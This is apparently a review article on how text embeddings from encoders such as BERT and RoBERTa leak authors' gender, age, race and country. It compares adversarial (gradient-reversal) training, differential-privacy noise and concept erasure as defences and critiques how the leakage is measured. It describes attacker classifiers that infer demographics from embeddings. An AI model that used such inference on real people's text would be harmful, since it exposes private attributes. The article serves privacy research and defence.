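# Adversarial training and differential-privacy noise for hiding author demographics in text embeddings

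## What a text embedding reveals about its author, and how the leak is measured

A text embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred long, that a language model called the encoder computes from a piece of text. The encoder gives texts with similar meanings similar embeddings, so other programs can search, sort and classify documents by doing arithmetic on the embeddings. A review site, for example, might feed its embeddings to a small classifier that predicts each review's star rating. Predicting the rating is then the main task.

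A classifier can often use a text embedding to predict facts the writer never meant to disclose, such as their gender, age or country of residence. These facts are called private attributes, and the classifier is called the attacker. Since about 2018, researchers have tried to make such attackers less accurate, mainly by training the encoder against a simulated attacker or by adding random noise to its output. Published comparisons disagree about which works better, in large part because teams measured the leak differently.

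### Why the author shows through

Encoders such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, learn by filling in missing words across billions of words of text. The writer's age, sex and home country each help a little in predicting the missing word. For example, Americans usually write "line" where Britons write "queue". This training doesn't reward the encoder for discarding such cues, so many of them end up in the vector.

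Some phrases are obvious cues to an author's gender. *Blog Data Showdown* (2025), a comparison of gender classifiers for blog posts, uses embeddings of 512 and 768 numbers and in some runs adds a hand-made signal based on relationship phrases, with "my wife" suggesting a male author and "my husband" a female one. Deleting such phrases would not solve the problem, because readers can often infer a removed attribute from the words around it, as Sousa and Kern (2022) point out in *How to Keep Text Private?*, a review of privacy methods for language processing. For example, a description of a town may still identify it after its name is removed.

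*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) reports that a simple classifier using word frequencies predicted patients' race group better than chance from machine-written clinical summaries, although the summaries rarely mentioned it. The signal probably came from other illnesses, medication, social history and patterns of care. The private attribute here is the patient's rather than the writer's, but the leak works the same way.

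### The threat

Maheshwari, Denis and colleagues (2022), in *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders*, describe the usual scenario. A user's device runs the encoder and sends only the embedding, not the raw text, to a server, which computes the main task. The server's operator, or an eavesdropper on the connection, can still run an attacker model on the embedding.

To train that attacker, the eavesdropper needs embeddings paired with known attributes. If the encoder is public, the eavesdropper can easily make them by collecting posts from people who state their gender on their profiles and embedding the posts, then fit a classifier. If the encoder is not public, a few labelled vectors are enough. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studies shared embeddings of medical images, assumes that an attacker knows the sensitive attribute for some of the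 released samples, as when a hospital uses its own patients' records to infer facts about other hospitals' patients. Vectors from an unknown encoder can also leak attributes. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduced vec2vec, a method for translating embeddings from one model's space into another's, and found that attributes of the documents remained predictable after the translation.

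Plant, Giuffrida and Gkatzia (2022), in *You Are What You Write*, imagine an insurer that infers customers' demographics from their writing, because the law in some places forbids it to ask for them, and sets prices accordingly. An eavesdropper may also rebuild much of the text from its embedding, as *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) demonstrates on commercial embedding models, or test whether a given person's data was used to train a model. A defence against one of these attacks may not stop the others.

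### Two families of defence

Adversarial methods train an encoder for its main task alongside an attacker, a classifier that learns to predict the private attribute, and use what the attacker learns to make the attribute harder to predict. Gradient reversal, the most common version, flips the sign of the attacker's gradient before it reaches the encoder, so that each update changes the encoder in the direction that increases the attacker's error. A related method, cross-gradient training, shifts one classifier's inputs in the direction that raises another classifier's error, so that the first learns to handle variation in the private attribute. Both methods need examples labelled with the attribute they are meant to hide, and neither guarantees protection against attackers other than the one used in training.

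Noise methods come from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation's output can reveal about its input. In the local version, the device adds enough random noise to the embedding before sending it that any two texts produce similar ranges of output. The privacy budget, ε, sets how similar these ranges must be, and a smaller ε means more noise and a stricter guarantee. Metric differential privacy relaxes the guarantee so that texts close in meaning are hard to tell apart but very different texts remain distinguishable. Plant and colleagues test a version that replaces words with near neighbours instead of sending a noisy vector. Noise methods don't need a list of attributes to hide, and their guarantee holds against any attacker, but the noise also degrades information the main task needs. Some schemes combine noise with an adversary.

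A third line of work, concept erasure, edits embeddings after the encoder is trained. Much of the recent thinking about how to test a defence comes from this work.

### What undefended embeddings leak

The most detailed comparison of the two families, by Plant and colleagues, uses reviews from Trustpilot, a consumer review site, which Dirk Hovy, Anders Johannsen and Anders Søgaard collected in 2015. The main task is to predict each review's rating, on a five-point scale, from its text. Reviewers could add their gender, birth year and place of residence to their profiles, and the attacker tries to predict these details. The reviews date from 2008 to 2015 and come from Denmark, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States.

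The labels are imperfect. Few users filled in everything. Among British users, 62% had a gender on record but only 7% had an age. Plant and colleagues kept only reviews with both, so their sample is limited to users who were more willing to share personal details. Hovy and colleagues filled in some missing genders from first names, whenever a name occurred more than three times and at least 95% of those occurrences had the same gender. Precise places were too sparse to use, so "location" means country. Age means one of three bins (under 36, 36 to 45, over 46), based on the reviewer's age in 2021. A woman who wrote a review in 2010 at the age of 30 is therefore in the 36 to 45 bin, and an attacker that correctly inferred from the review that she was 30 when she wrote it would be marked wrong.

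The English part contains 194,607 reviews, of which 38,921 form the test set. Plant and colleagues built the test set by choosing a random point in a space of texts and taking its nearest neighbours. The test reviews therefore resemble each other more than they resemble the training data, which makes the test harder than one on randomly drawn reviews.

Each review went through a pretrained encoder and then two layers of 64 units, whose output fed two separate classifiers, one for the rating and one for a private attribute. Seven encoders were tested. GloVe and Komninos are older collections of fixed word vectors, while BERT, its multilingual version, RoBERTa, ALBERT and GPT-2 are language models from 2018 and 2019 that take context into account. The table below gives the attacker's accuracy and its F1, a score between 0 and 1 that balances false alarms against misses. The bottom row gives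 the scores of a constant predictor, which always predicts the most common class.

| Encoder | Gender: accuracy / F1 | Country: accuracy / F1 | Age: accuracy / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.749 / 0.674 | 0.732 / 0.661 | 0.752 / 0.674 |
| Komninos | 0.749 / 0.668 | 0.713 / 0.630 | 0.757 / 0.680 |
| BERT | 0.788 / 0.737 | 0.794 / 0.749 | 0.794 / 0.746 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.763 / 0.712 | 0.749 / 0.696 | 0.752 / 0.691 |
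| RoBERTa | 0.802 / 0.765 | 0.811 / 0.771 | 0.811 / 0.773 |
| ALBERT | 0.795 / 0.779 | 0.806 / 0.765 | 0.801 / 0.754 |
| GPT-2 | 0.792 / 0.758 | 0.789 / 0.730 | 0.756 / 0.753 |
| Constant predictor | 0.537 / 0.375 | 0.755 / 0.649 | 0.599 / 0.449 |

Every encoder's embeddings leak information about the author's gender. An attacker predicting gender reaches an F1 of 0.674 with GloVe, 0.737 with BERT and 0.765 with RoBERTa, compared with 0.375 for a baseline that ignores the text. The encoders that are most useful for predicting the rating also tend to make the attacker most accurate. Plant and colleagues suggest that a model which captures more of a text's context also captures more of its author's style.

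The gaps between encoders are less reliable than the gap to the bottom row. In a separate experiment on attacker size, the same BERT encoder with an attacker of the same shape scored 0.663 on gender instead of 0.737. That difference is larger than the one between GloVe and BERT in the table, and Plant and colleagues do not explain it.

Text embeddings in other languages also leak information about the author's gender. Without any defence, the gender attacker's F1 ranged from 0.645 to 0.724 on French reviews, from 0.612 to 0.683 on German ones and from 0.589 to 0.620 on Norwegian ones. The country attackers scored 0.985 in French and 0.995 in Norwegian, but only because nearly all the reviews in each language come from a single country. Plant and colleagues acknowledge that always guessing that country does as well.

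Maheshwari and colleagues found leaks of a similar size on other data. A two-layer attacker predicted a binary race label from tweet embeddings with 86.6% accuracy, though the dataset's makers had inferred those labels from dialect. The attacker predicted the subject's gender from embeddings of short professional biographies with 75.9% accuracy.

All of these encoders are old by 2026 standards, and direct measurements of gender, age and location leakage on current embedding models are scarce. The closest evidence concerns style. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) scored 40 models on how well their vectors capture a text's style rather than its content. Qwen3-Embedding-8B did poorly, although it is among the top five on the standard benchmark for general-purpose embeddings. A simple classifier trained to predict linguistic features from its vectors reached 43.0% accuracy, against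 55.2% for the large BERT model and 57.9% for the large RoBERTa model. On retrieving other texts by the same author, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 35.2 out of 100, against 58.9 and 61.1 for the two older models.

The newer model may still reveal the demographics of a text's author. STEB includes nine demographic datasets, but none of its tasks trains a classifier to predict gender, age or place. Even with less information about style, an embedding that represents meaning can reveal these traits through content such as the phrase "my wife", the products people review and the places they mention.

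Newer language models hold information about an author's demographics. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) examines the recurrent state of a Qwen model, which is the running memory it keeps as it reads, not an embedding. The test used 300 authors from SynthPAI, a collection of synthetic online comments labelled with personal attributes. A predictor given 8,192 of the state's numbers, about 0.17% of the total, estimated age with an average error of 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the median age. Its estimates were within five years for 47.7% of authors, compared with 24.0% for the median. Predictions of sex, relationship status and education were also better than always guessing the most common answer. Because the comments are synthetic, it is uncertain how well these results carry over to real writers.

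### Scoring an attacker

Accuracy alone can overstate what an embedding reveals, because an attacker can score well by always guessing the most common class. Leakage here means the attacker's accuracy minus the accuracy of that constant guess, though Maheshwari and colleagues use the word for the attacker's plain accuracy. Attackers on RoBERTa embeddings are almost equally accurate on gender (80.2%) and country (81.1%). But 53.7% of the test reviews share one gender, while 75.5% come from one country, almost certainly the United Kingdom. Leakage is therefore 26.5 percentage points for gender and only 5.6 for country. With GloVe embeddings, the country attacker's accuracy is 73.2%, which is 2.3 points below always guessing the most common country.

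F1 has its own floor, which takes a short calculation to find. For any one class, precision is the fraction of the classifier's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the fraction of the class's true members that it finds. F1 combines them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Let p be the share of the commonest class, and let the classifier predict that class every time. It finds every member, so recall is 1. Its predictions are correct a fraction p of the time, so precision is p. The F1 for the commonest class is therefore 2p/(1 + p). The classifier never predicts any other class, and those classes score 0 by convention. The weighted average multiplies each class's F1 by that class's share and adds up the results, which leaves

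weighted F1 = p × 2p/(1 + p) = 2p²/(1 + p).

The formula holds for any number of classes. For gender, p = 0.537, so the formula gives 2 × 0.537² / 1.537 = 0.375.

The values of p in this calculation come from attacks on an auto-encoder that Plant and colleagues tested alongside the seven encoders. They trained this network on the reviews alone to compress a text and reproduce it. Its attackers scored an accuracy of 0.537 and an F1 of 0.375 on gender, 0.755 and 0.649 on country, and 0.599 and 0.449 on age. Putting each accuracy into the formula gives the matching F1 to within one unit in the last digit. (An unweighted average would give 0.349 for gender, so the reported F1 must be the weighted average.) Because all three scores match, these attackers were almost certainly constant predictors.

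Plant and colleagues read the row as a sign that ready-made encoders outperform the auto-encoder. It also shows that an attacker can score exactly 0.375 when there is no defence, so that score alone is not evidence that a defence works.

Weighted F1 is also misleading because two attackers with no information about the author can get different scores. On gender, an attacker that flips a fair coin for each review scores about 0.50, while the constant predictor scores 0.375. A defence that moved an attacker from 0.50 to 0.375 would change how the attacker guesses without protecting anyone further. The two ends of the F1 scale therefore do not mean total privacy and no privacy, and the percentage reductions in F1 that papers often quote have no natural zero.

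### Which attacker does the measuring

Many of the defended scores in the same paper are also exactly 0.375, 0.649 or 0.449. The attacker in each of those runs had stopped using its input. The score would be the same whether the defence had removed the information from the embedding or the information was still there and the attacker had failed to learn to extract it.

Such failures happen easily when the attacker and encoder train together. Imagine an encoder that puts men's reviews on one side of some axis and women's on the other, but swaps the sides every few training steps. Each rule the attacker learns soon becomes backwards, so it eventually does best by ignoring the embedding and always predicting the most common class. Once training stops, the sides stay fixed, and a new classifier trained on the finished embeddings can easily predict gender from them. Real training is messier, but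 the encoder can still stay ahead of the attacker by changing how it encodes gender, which is easier than removing the information.

A co-trained attacker takes part in training the defence. A fresh attacker is trained from scratch once the encoder is frozen. The tester embeds a labelled set of texts, trains a new classifier on some of them and scores it on the rest. If the defence adds noise, the new classifier must also train on noisy vectors, as a real eavesdropper would. In 2018 Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg showed why testing with a fresh attacker matters. Their classifiers, trained after the fact, recovered demographic attributes that adversarial training had supposedly removed from the embeddings. Plant and colleagues used co-trained attackers throughout.

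Testing with a newly trained attacker has since become the norm in concept erasure. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train new classifiers on edited vectors from BERT, GPT-2, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and LLaMA-3.2-1B, one for the private attribute and one for the main task. Chance accuracy for gender is about 56% on their set of biographies, so they treat that as the floor. They also repeat the 2018 finding that adversarial training alone does not guarantee that a concept has been removed.

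An attacker that succeeds proves there is a leak, but even a newly trained attacker can be weak. As He and colleagues observe, a chance-level score may only mean that the attacker did not exploit the information. They add that some erasure methods guarantee that a linear classifier scores at chance on the data used to fit the eraser, so a test on those data gives no evidence that the information is gone. The tester needs texts that neither the attacker nor the defence has seen, and ideally tries several kinds of attacker and reports the best result.

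Plant and colleagues tested whether a larger attacker finds more by varying its depth from one layer to five and its width from 50 units per layer to 500. On undefended BERT embeddings, the gender F1 stayed between 0.646 and 0.685 with no trend, so attacker size was evidently not the limiting factor there. They did not test other ways to strengthen the attacker, such as giving it more labelled examples or training it after the encoder is frozen. On defended embeddings, training after the encoder is frozen is the change most likely to matter.

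### Effort, and what the main task gives away

An attacker's accuracy doesn't measure how much training data it needed to reach that accuracy. Minimum description length, which Elena Voita and Ivan Titov adapted to this purpose in 2020, takes this into account. Suppose two people both have the same embeddings, and one must send the other the list of authors' genders in as few bits as possible. The sender trains a classifier on a small first portion of the list, uses its predictions to compress the next portion, retrains on both, and continues to the end. The longer the message has to be, the better the embeddings hide gender. If gender is easy to read from the vectors, the classifier predicts well after a few examples and the message is short. If the vectors contain no information about gender, each label takes nearly a full bit (0.996 bits when the split is 53.7 to 46.3).

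Maheshwari and colleagues report both measures. On tweets, description length was 15.2 with undefended embeddings and 31.3 with random guessing, so the embeddings shortened it by about half. On the biographies the figures were 174.0 and 265.4, a reduction of about a third. The values depend on the dataset and the length of the vector, so they can rank defences on one dataset but cannot be compared between datasets. Like every attacker-based measure, description length also depends on the classifier the tester chose, and a better one might need fewer bits.

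All of these scores miss the demographic information in the main-task label, which is not in the private part of the embedding. If women give five stars more often than men, the rating is itself evidence of gender, and no defence can hide that evidence while keeping the rating predictable. He and colleagues calculate how much the label reveals. They score attackers by the probability that a random member of one group ranks above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance. If a fraction a of one group and a fraction b of the other have a given main-task label, an attacker using that label alone scores 0.5 + |a − b|/2. For example, if 70% of women's reviews and 50% of men's gave five stars (invented figures), anyone who knew the rating would score 0.60 without seeing the embedding.

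Comparing an attack with that reference can also miss a leak. In the chest X-rays He and colleagues studied, the main task was a diagnosis and the private attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. After erasure, an attack on the embeddings did worse at predicting the tube than the diagnosis alone would have, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The argument applies to text as well as images, so an attacker that scores at chance over all the reviews together may still be able to predict gender among the one-star reviews.

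## Gradient reversal: training the encoder against an attacker

Gradient reversal comes from domain adaptation, which means training a classifier on labelled examples of one kind so that it also works on unlabelled examples of another. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) used labelled pictures of plain digits to train a network that could also read digits printed over photographs. As the network learned to recognise digits, a second classifier learned to predict from its internal features which kind of picture they came from. Training made the features of the two kinds more alike, and accuracy on the digits over photographs rose from 57.5% to 81.5%. Ajakan, Germain and colleagues (2014) tested a similar network on sentiment classification in *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks*.

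To hide an author's gender, a team trains the attacker to predict "man or woman" instead of "plain or photograph" and leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged.

### One training step

The main classifier and the co-trained attacker both take the encoder's embedding, h, as input. Each training step uses a small batch of texts with both task and demographic labels, and has four stages.

1. The encoder computes h for each text, and both classifiers make their predictions from it.
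2. Each prediction receives a cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct answer. The loss is near 0 for a confident correct answer and 0.69 for an even guess between two classes. Averaging over the batch gives L_main and L_att.
3. Backpropagation works out the gradients, meaning how much each loss would change if each weight changed slightly. A gradient reversal layer sits between h and the attacker. It passes h through unchanged on the way forward and multiplies the attacker's gradient by −λ on the way back.
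4. Each part takes a small step, of size μ, against the gradient that reached it:

main classifier: θ_m ← θ_m − μ ∂L_main/∂θ_m

attacker: θ_a ← θ_a − μ ∂L_att/∂θ_a

encoder: θ_e ← θ_e − μ (∂L_main/∂θ_e − λ ∂L_att/∂θ_e)

The same step therefore makes the attacker better at predicting gender and changes the encoder to make gender harder to predict. Suppose that raising one encoder weight slightly would raise the main-task loss at a rate of 0.30 and lower the attacker's loss at a rate of 0.10. With λ = 1, the encoder's combined gradient is 0.30 − (−0.10) = 0.40, so the update lowers the weight more than the main task alone would, because a higher weight helps the attacker. Without the sign flip, the combined gradient would be 0.20, and the encoder would be trained to make gender easier to predict.

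The three updates together look for a solution to

min over θ_e and θ_m, max over θ_a, of L_main − λ L_att.

The attacker maximises this expression by making its own loss small. The encoder minimises it by keeping the main-task loss small and the attacker's loss large. The adversarial weight λ sets how much the attacker's loss counts relative to the main-task loss, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

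A new attacker guesses badly, so its early gradients are mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore raise λ from 0 to 1 as training proceeds. If p is the fraction of training completed, their schedule is

λ = 2 / (1 + exp(−10p)) − 1,

which gives 0.46 a tenth of the way through, 0.76 at a fifth and 0.99 at the halfway point. They did not tune the constant 10. A longer account of the method, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), applies the schedule only to the encoder. The attacker trains at full strength from the start, so that it learns as fast as the main classifier.

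### First results on text

Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, applied the method to author demographics. They drew 10,000 English reviews from each of the five countries in the Trustpilot data described above. They trained a convolutional network, which scans a text for short word patterns, to predict the rating. They also trained a small attacker for each attribute to predict the author's age group (under 35 or over 45), sex or country. They set λ to 0.001 for every attacker. The table gives the F1 for the rating and the accuracy of each co-trained attacker on test reviews, in per cent.

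| Training | Rating F1 | Age | Sex | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant predictor | – | 57.8 | 62.3 | 20.0 |
| No defence | 40.1 | 65.3 | 66.9 | 53.4 |
| Against the age attacker | 40.1 | 61.1 | 65.6 | 41.0 |
| Against the sex attacker | 39.9 | 61.8 | 62.9 | 42.7 |
| Against the country attacker | 40.2 | 62.2 | 66.8 | 22.1 |
| Against all three | 40.2 | 61.8 | 62.5 | 28.1 |

Training against all three attackers cut leakage from 4.6 points to 0.2 for sex, from 33.4 to 8.1 for country and from 7.5 to 4.0 for age, without lowering the rating F1. In a second experiment, on part-of-speech tagging, adversarial training raised average accuracy on African-American English from 71.7% to 77.0%. Li and colleagues attribute this gain to a regularising effect, in which the extra loss keeps the network from fitting quirks of its training data.

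All the attacker scores come from the attackers that took part in training. Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text*, pointed out that such scores can overestimate privacy, and instead trained a new attacker on the frozen encoder. They used the same reviews, split by country, with an LSTM encoder, which reads a text word by word.

One version of adversarial training has the encoder try to make the attacker predict the opposite label, whereas gradient reversal increases the attacker's loss on the correct label. Let q be the probability that the attacker assigns to the correct one of two labels. With gradient reversal, the gradient that reaches the encoder is proportional to 1 − q, which is close to zero when the attacker is confidently right. With the opposite label, it is proportional to q, which is largest in that case. Ganin and Lempitsky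 tried the same substitution on images and saw no significant improvement.

Coavoux and colleagues measured much smaller gains than Li and colleagues. Undefended embeddings leaked 2.7 points on average across gender, age and the five countries, and adversarial training removed 0.4 points, about a sixth. When they added each author's gender and age to the start of the review, the average leak rose to 5.1 points and the defence removed about a third of it. On blog posts it removed 3.4 of 9.0 points. Main-task accuracy usually changed by less than a point. These figures may understate what the method can do, because Coavoux and colleagues fixed the adversarial weight at 1 without tuning it and chose among trained models by main-task accuracy alone.

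The defence had a much stronger effect on news articles, where the private information was which well-known people an article mentioned. On one news collection, it lowered both the attacker's F1 and topic accuracy by 14.5 points. Topic accuracy fell from 76.5% to 62.0%, while always guessing the most common topic scores 57.8%. The names in an article are good evidence of its topic, so the encoder could not hide them without losing information about the topic.

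### A chance-level attacker and a leaking embedding

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, compared the two kinds of attacker on two collections of tweets. One collection has race labels inferred from location and dialect, and the other has gender and age labels that annotators took from the profiles of 436 users. The main task was to predict either whether a tweet's emojis were positive or negative, or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They first removed the emojis and user names, and they balanced the data so that random guessing scored 50% on every label.

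The encoder was a one-layer LSTM. The co-trained attacker and the fresh attacker were both networks with one hidden layer of 300 units, and they were trained and tested on the same tweets. Elazar and Goldberg call this the worst case for the fresh attacker, since the defence had already been applied to those texts.

During training on sentiment and race, the co-trained attacker's accuracy dropped to around 50% and stayed there. It was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, but a fresh attacker trained on the same encoder's embeddings reached 56.0%. In all four pairings, the co-trained attacker scored about 50% and the fresh one scored higher, as follows (accuracies in per cent).

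| Main task and attribute | Main task: undefended → defended | Fresh attacker: undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4 → 64.7 | 64.5 → 56.0 |
| Mention, race | 81.2 → 81.5 | 71.5 → 63.1 |
| Mention, gender | 77.5 → 75.6 | 60.1 → 58.5 |
| Mention, age | 74.7 → 72.5 | 59.4 → 57.3 |

Adversarial training cut the race leak by 59% on the sentiment task and 39% on the mention task. It cut the leak by only 16% for gender and 22% for age, so it did little to stop an eavesdropper interested in those attributes.

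The fresh attacker did even better, at 59.7%, on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training. Elazar and Goldberg also tested whether the encoder and its attacker had merely memorised how to remove race information from the training tweets. They trained fresh attackers on nine tenths of those tweets and tested them on the rest. These attackers still predicted race with up to 64.3% accuracy, so the defence had left race information even in the tweets it was trained on.

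They then tried to strengthen the co-trained attacker by enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, raising λ, and training the encoder against several attackers with different random starting weights. The table shows how many percentage points the fresh attacker's accuracy was from 50%. The race results come from the sentiment task, and the gender and age results come from the mention task.

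| Co-trained attacker | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| One, 300 units, λ = 1 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| One, 500 units | 6.7 | 8.1 | 4.3 |
| One, 8,000 units | 7.1 | 5.4 | 9.8 |
| One, λ = 1.5 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 6.8 |
| Two attackers | 7.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Three attackers | 6.5 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| Five attackers | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

Using five attackers reduced the leak most consistently, but no setting eliminated it. Larger attackers reduced the gender leak, left the race leak unchanged or made it worse, and had erratic effects on age, where 5,000 units left a larger leak (10.2 points) than no defence at all. Stronger pressure also made training unstable. At λ = 5 the sentiment classifier never got above 50%, and with ten attackers the main task failed to train.

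The leak was worse when race and sentiment were correlated in the training tweets, as private attributes and main-task labels often are in practice. With an undefended encoder, the leak about race was then 23.5 points. Co-training the encoder against one attacker reduced it to 10.6, and using five attackers reduced it to 8.6. Larger attackers were less effective in training than the standard one, leaving a leak of between 13.8 and 19.4 points.

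### Why defeating one attacker is not enough

The attacker's average loss splits into two parts:

L_att = H(z | h) + D.

H(z | h) is the uncertainty about the attribute z that would remain for a perfect attacker who had seen the embedding. D is the extra loss the actual attacker incurs because its predicted probabilities differ from the true ones, and it is never negative. The reversed gradient trains the encoder to raise L_att, which it can do by increasing either part. A larger H means that the embedding contains less information about z, whereas a larger D means only that this particular attacker's predictions are further from the true probabilities. With two equally common classes, an attacker loss of 0.69, the same as a constant predictor's, is therefore compatible with any H from 0 to 0.69.

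Training a fresh attacker on the frozen encoder shrinks D as far as the attacker's design and data allow. In theory, the min-max objective includes the same safeguard, because it evaluates the encoder against the best attacker. In practice, the attacker takes one small step for each step of the encoder. Ganin and Lempitsky stated in 2014 that the second classifier's loss measures how different two groups of features are, provided that the classifier has been trained to optimality.

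Suppose an attacker multiplies the embedding by a list of weights u and turns the result into a probability q that the author is a woman. Let z be 1 if she is and 0 if not. The gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the embedding is (q − z)u, so the reversed gradient pushes the embedding only along u. If the embedding also carries gender in a direction at right angles to u, nothing pushes against it. Once the attacker switches to that direction, the gradient stops acting on the old one, and the encoder can use it again. An attacker whose output no longer depends on the embedding has u = 0, so it sends back no gradient and the encoder trains on the main task alone. The constant-predictor scores in the comparison by Plant and colleagues may therefore come from runs in which the defence had stopped acting.

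On this account, several attackers should help because they cover several directions at once, and five attackers did help. Restarting the attacker from random weights every few passes should also have helped, by freeing it from any direction it was stuck on, but Elazar and Goldberg saw no improvement when they tried this. The result is inconclusive because a restarted attacker is also undertrained. By swapping parts between a well-defended and an undefended encoder, they found that most of the leak came from the recurrent layer that reads the word sequence and less from the vectors for individual words. Rare words also contributed. Tweets that fresh attackers classified reliably contained less frequent words, whose vectors had received fewer corrections.

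Domain adaptation can tolerate an imperfect attacker because only one classifier uses the features, and the theory in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* requires only that the attacker be at least as flexible as that classifier. An eavesdropper, however, can choose any classifier. The same paper also reports a test of how well its features mix the two domains, which involves training new linear classifiers on them. Li and colleagues left this test out when they applied the method to privacy.

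The number and type of co-trained attackers also matter. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) studied a different unwanted signal, clues that let a model answer a reasoning question from half of its input. Training against five attackers left less of this signal for a later classifier to relearn than training against one. Protection was better when the attacker and the later classifier were both linear or both nonlinear, so a defender would have to know which type the eavesdropper will use.

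### Replies and later tests

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) tested whether the leak reflected general differences in how men and women, or younger and older people, write. They repeated the gender and age experiments, then applied the same fresh attackers, without retraining, to blogs, hotel reviews, two new sets of tweets and other social media posts.

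The attacker's accuracy on held-out tweets from the original collection, by authors it had not trained on, was 53.5% for age and 53.7% for gender with adversarial training, compared with 67.9% and 56.8% without it. On the other samples, almost every score was within three percentage points of 50%, with or without the defence. The exception was age on blogs, where the attacker reached 55.1% with the defence and 50.6% without. Twenty-eight volunteers read the tweets that the attackers had classified most confidently and could not reliably tell the author's gender. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the attackers had learned correlations specific to one sample of tweets.

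This weakens the evidence that the encoders had learned anything lasting about gender or age, and it supports testing on new authors and new kinds of text. It is less reassuring about eavesdroppers, because an attacker trained on tweets and moved unchanged to hotel reviews is a weak one, and an eavesdropper with access to the encoder could train on labelled hotel reviews. The study also did not revisit race, where the leak was larger and persisted on unseen tweets. Barrett and colleagues call their finding orthogonal to the 2018 paper's main claim, that adversarial training does not always remove the attribute.

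Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, returned to using several attackers. Attackers that differ only in their random starting weights tend to learn the same thing, so Han and colleagues added a loss that grows when two attackers' internal features overlap. Minimising this loss pushes the features towards orthogonality, so that each attacker relies on different clues. They trained the sentiment model on top of a fixed pretrained encoder, using tweets in which race and sentiment were strongly linked (80% of tweets fell in two of the four combinations), and tested it on balanced data. They then trained new linear classifiers to recover race, one from the final hidden layer and one from the sentiment model's output. The table gives averages over ten runs, in per cent.

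| Training | Sentiment accuracy | Race from hidden layer | Race from output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.6 | 85.6 | 70.1 |
| One attacker | 74.3 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Three attackers | 74.1 | 85.3 | 63.2 |
| Three orthogonal attackers | 74.5 | 84.5 | 61.1 |
| Repeated linear projection (INLP) | 68.5 | 66.6 | 66.2 |

Adversarial training made the sentiment predictions fairer. With orthogonal attackers, the gap between the two groups in how often the model recognised a positive example fell from 31.8 points to 8.4. But race could be predicted from the hidden layer, which is what an eavesdropper would intercept, almost as easily as before. Han and colleagues conclude that none of the methods provides meaningful privacy, and suggest that achieving it would at least require training the pretrained encoder itself against the attacker.

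The difference between the last two columns also appears in work on fairness, where a co-trained attacker can be useful without hiding anything. One method in *BLIND* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) drops the reversal and instead gives a text less weight in the main-task loss when the attacker confidently predicts the attribute from it. With BERT on tweets, this reduced the gap in true positive rates between dialect groups from 0.267 to 0.124 and lowered sentiment accuracy from 77.9% to 76.2%.

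A more basic objection is that an attacker's accuracy may not reveal whether the encoder still uses the private attribute. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that, under simplifying assumptions, adversarial training can select an encoder that uses the attribute over one that doesn't, even though the attacker scores the same on both.

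A small example with invented numbers shows how training can favour mixing gender into an encoder's output even when an attacker gets no better at guessing it. Four people each have a profession feature and a gender feature. The points (1, 1) and (3, −1) belong to one profession, and (−1, −1) and (−3, 1) to the other. The encoder must reduce each person to a single number. If it keeps only the profession feature, it outputs 1, 3, −1 and −3. If it adds half the gender feature, it outputs 1.5, 2.5, −1.5 and −2.5. An attacker that guesses gender from the sign of the output is right for two people out of four in both cases. But adding the gender feature widens the gap between the professions from 2 to 3 (2.7 after correcting for scale), which makes the main classifier's task easier, so training favours it. The gap widens because the profession and gender features have the same sign for the people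 nearest the boundary.

Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction on fine-tuned RoBERTa encoders, with data that included the two tweet collections Elazar and Goldberg used. To measure how much the main classifier relied on the attribute, they took texts that break the usual link between attribute and label and compared its accuracy on them with that of a classifier trained without the link. Adversarial training did not significantly reduce this reliance on the tweets. It reduced reliance somewhat on a language-inference task, but the attacker's accuracy stopped falling at about the rate at which the attribute and main-task labels agreed. One would expect that accuracy from the main-task label alone, but an encoder that had kept some of the attribute could also produce it. When they started from a classifier that ignored the attribute, adversarial training made the classifier begin to use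 it.

Kumar and colleagues also criticize the 2018 test because an embedding can contain an attribute that the main classifier never uses. This is a serious objection for fairness but matters little for privacy, because the eavesdropper trains a separate classifier that can exploit any attribute in the embedding.

### Erasing the attribute after training

INLP, listed in the table above, is a form of concept erasure. It trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction the classifier used from every embedding, and repeats. Kumar and colleagues show that this can fail in the same way as adversarial training. If the attribute is correlated with the main-task label, the classifier's direction mixes the two, and each projection removes some of the information the main task needs. On their synthetic data, main-task accuracy eventually fell to 50%, even though the original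 main-task classifier had never used the attribute.

*LEACE* (2023) replaced the repeated training with a formula. For an embedding E it computes

E′ = E − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (E − μ).

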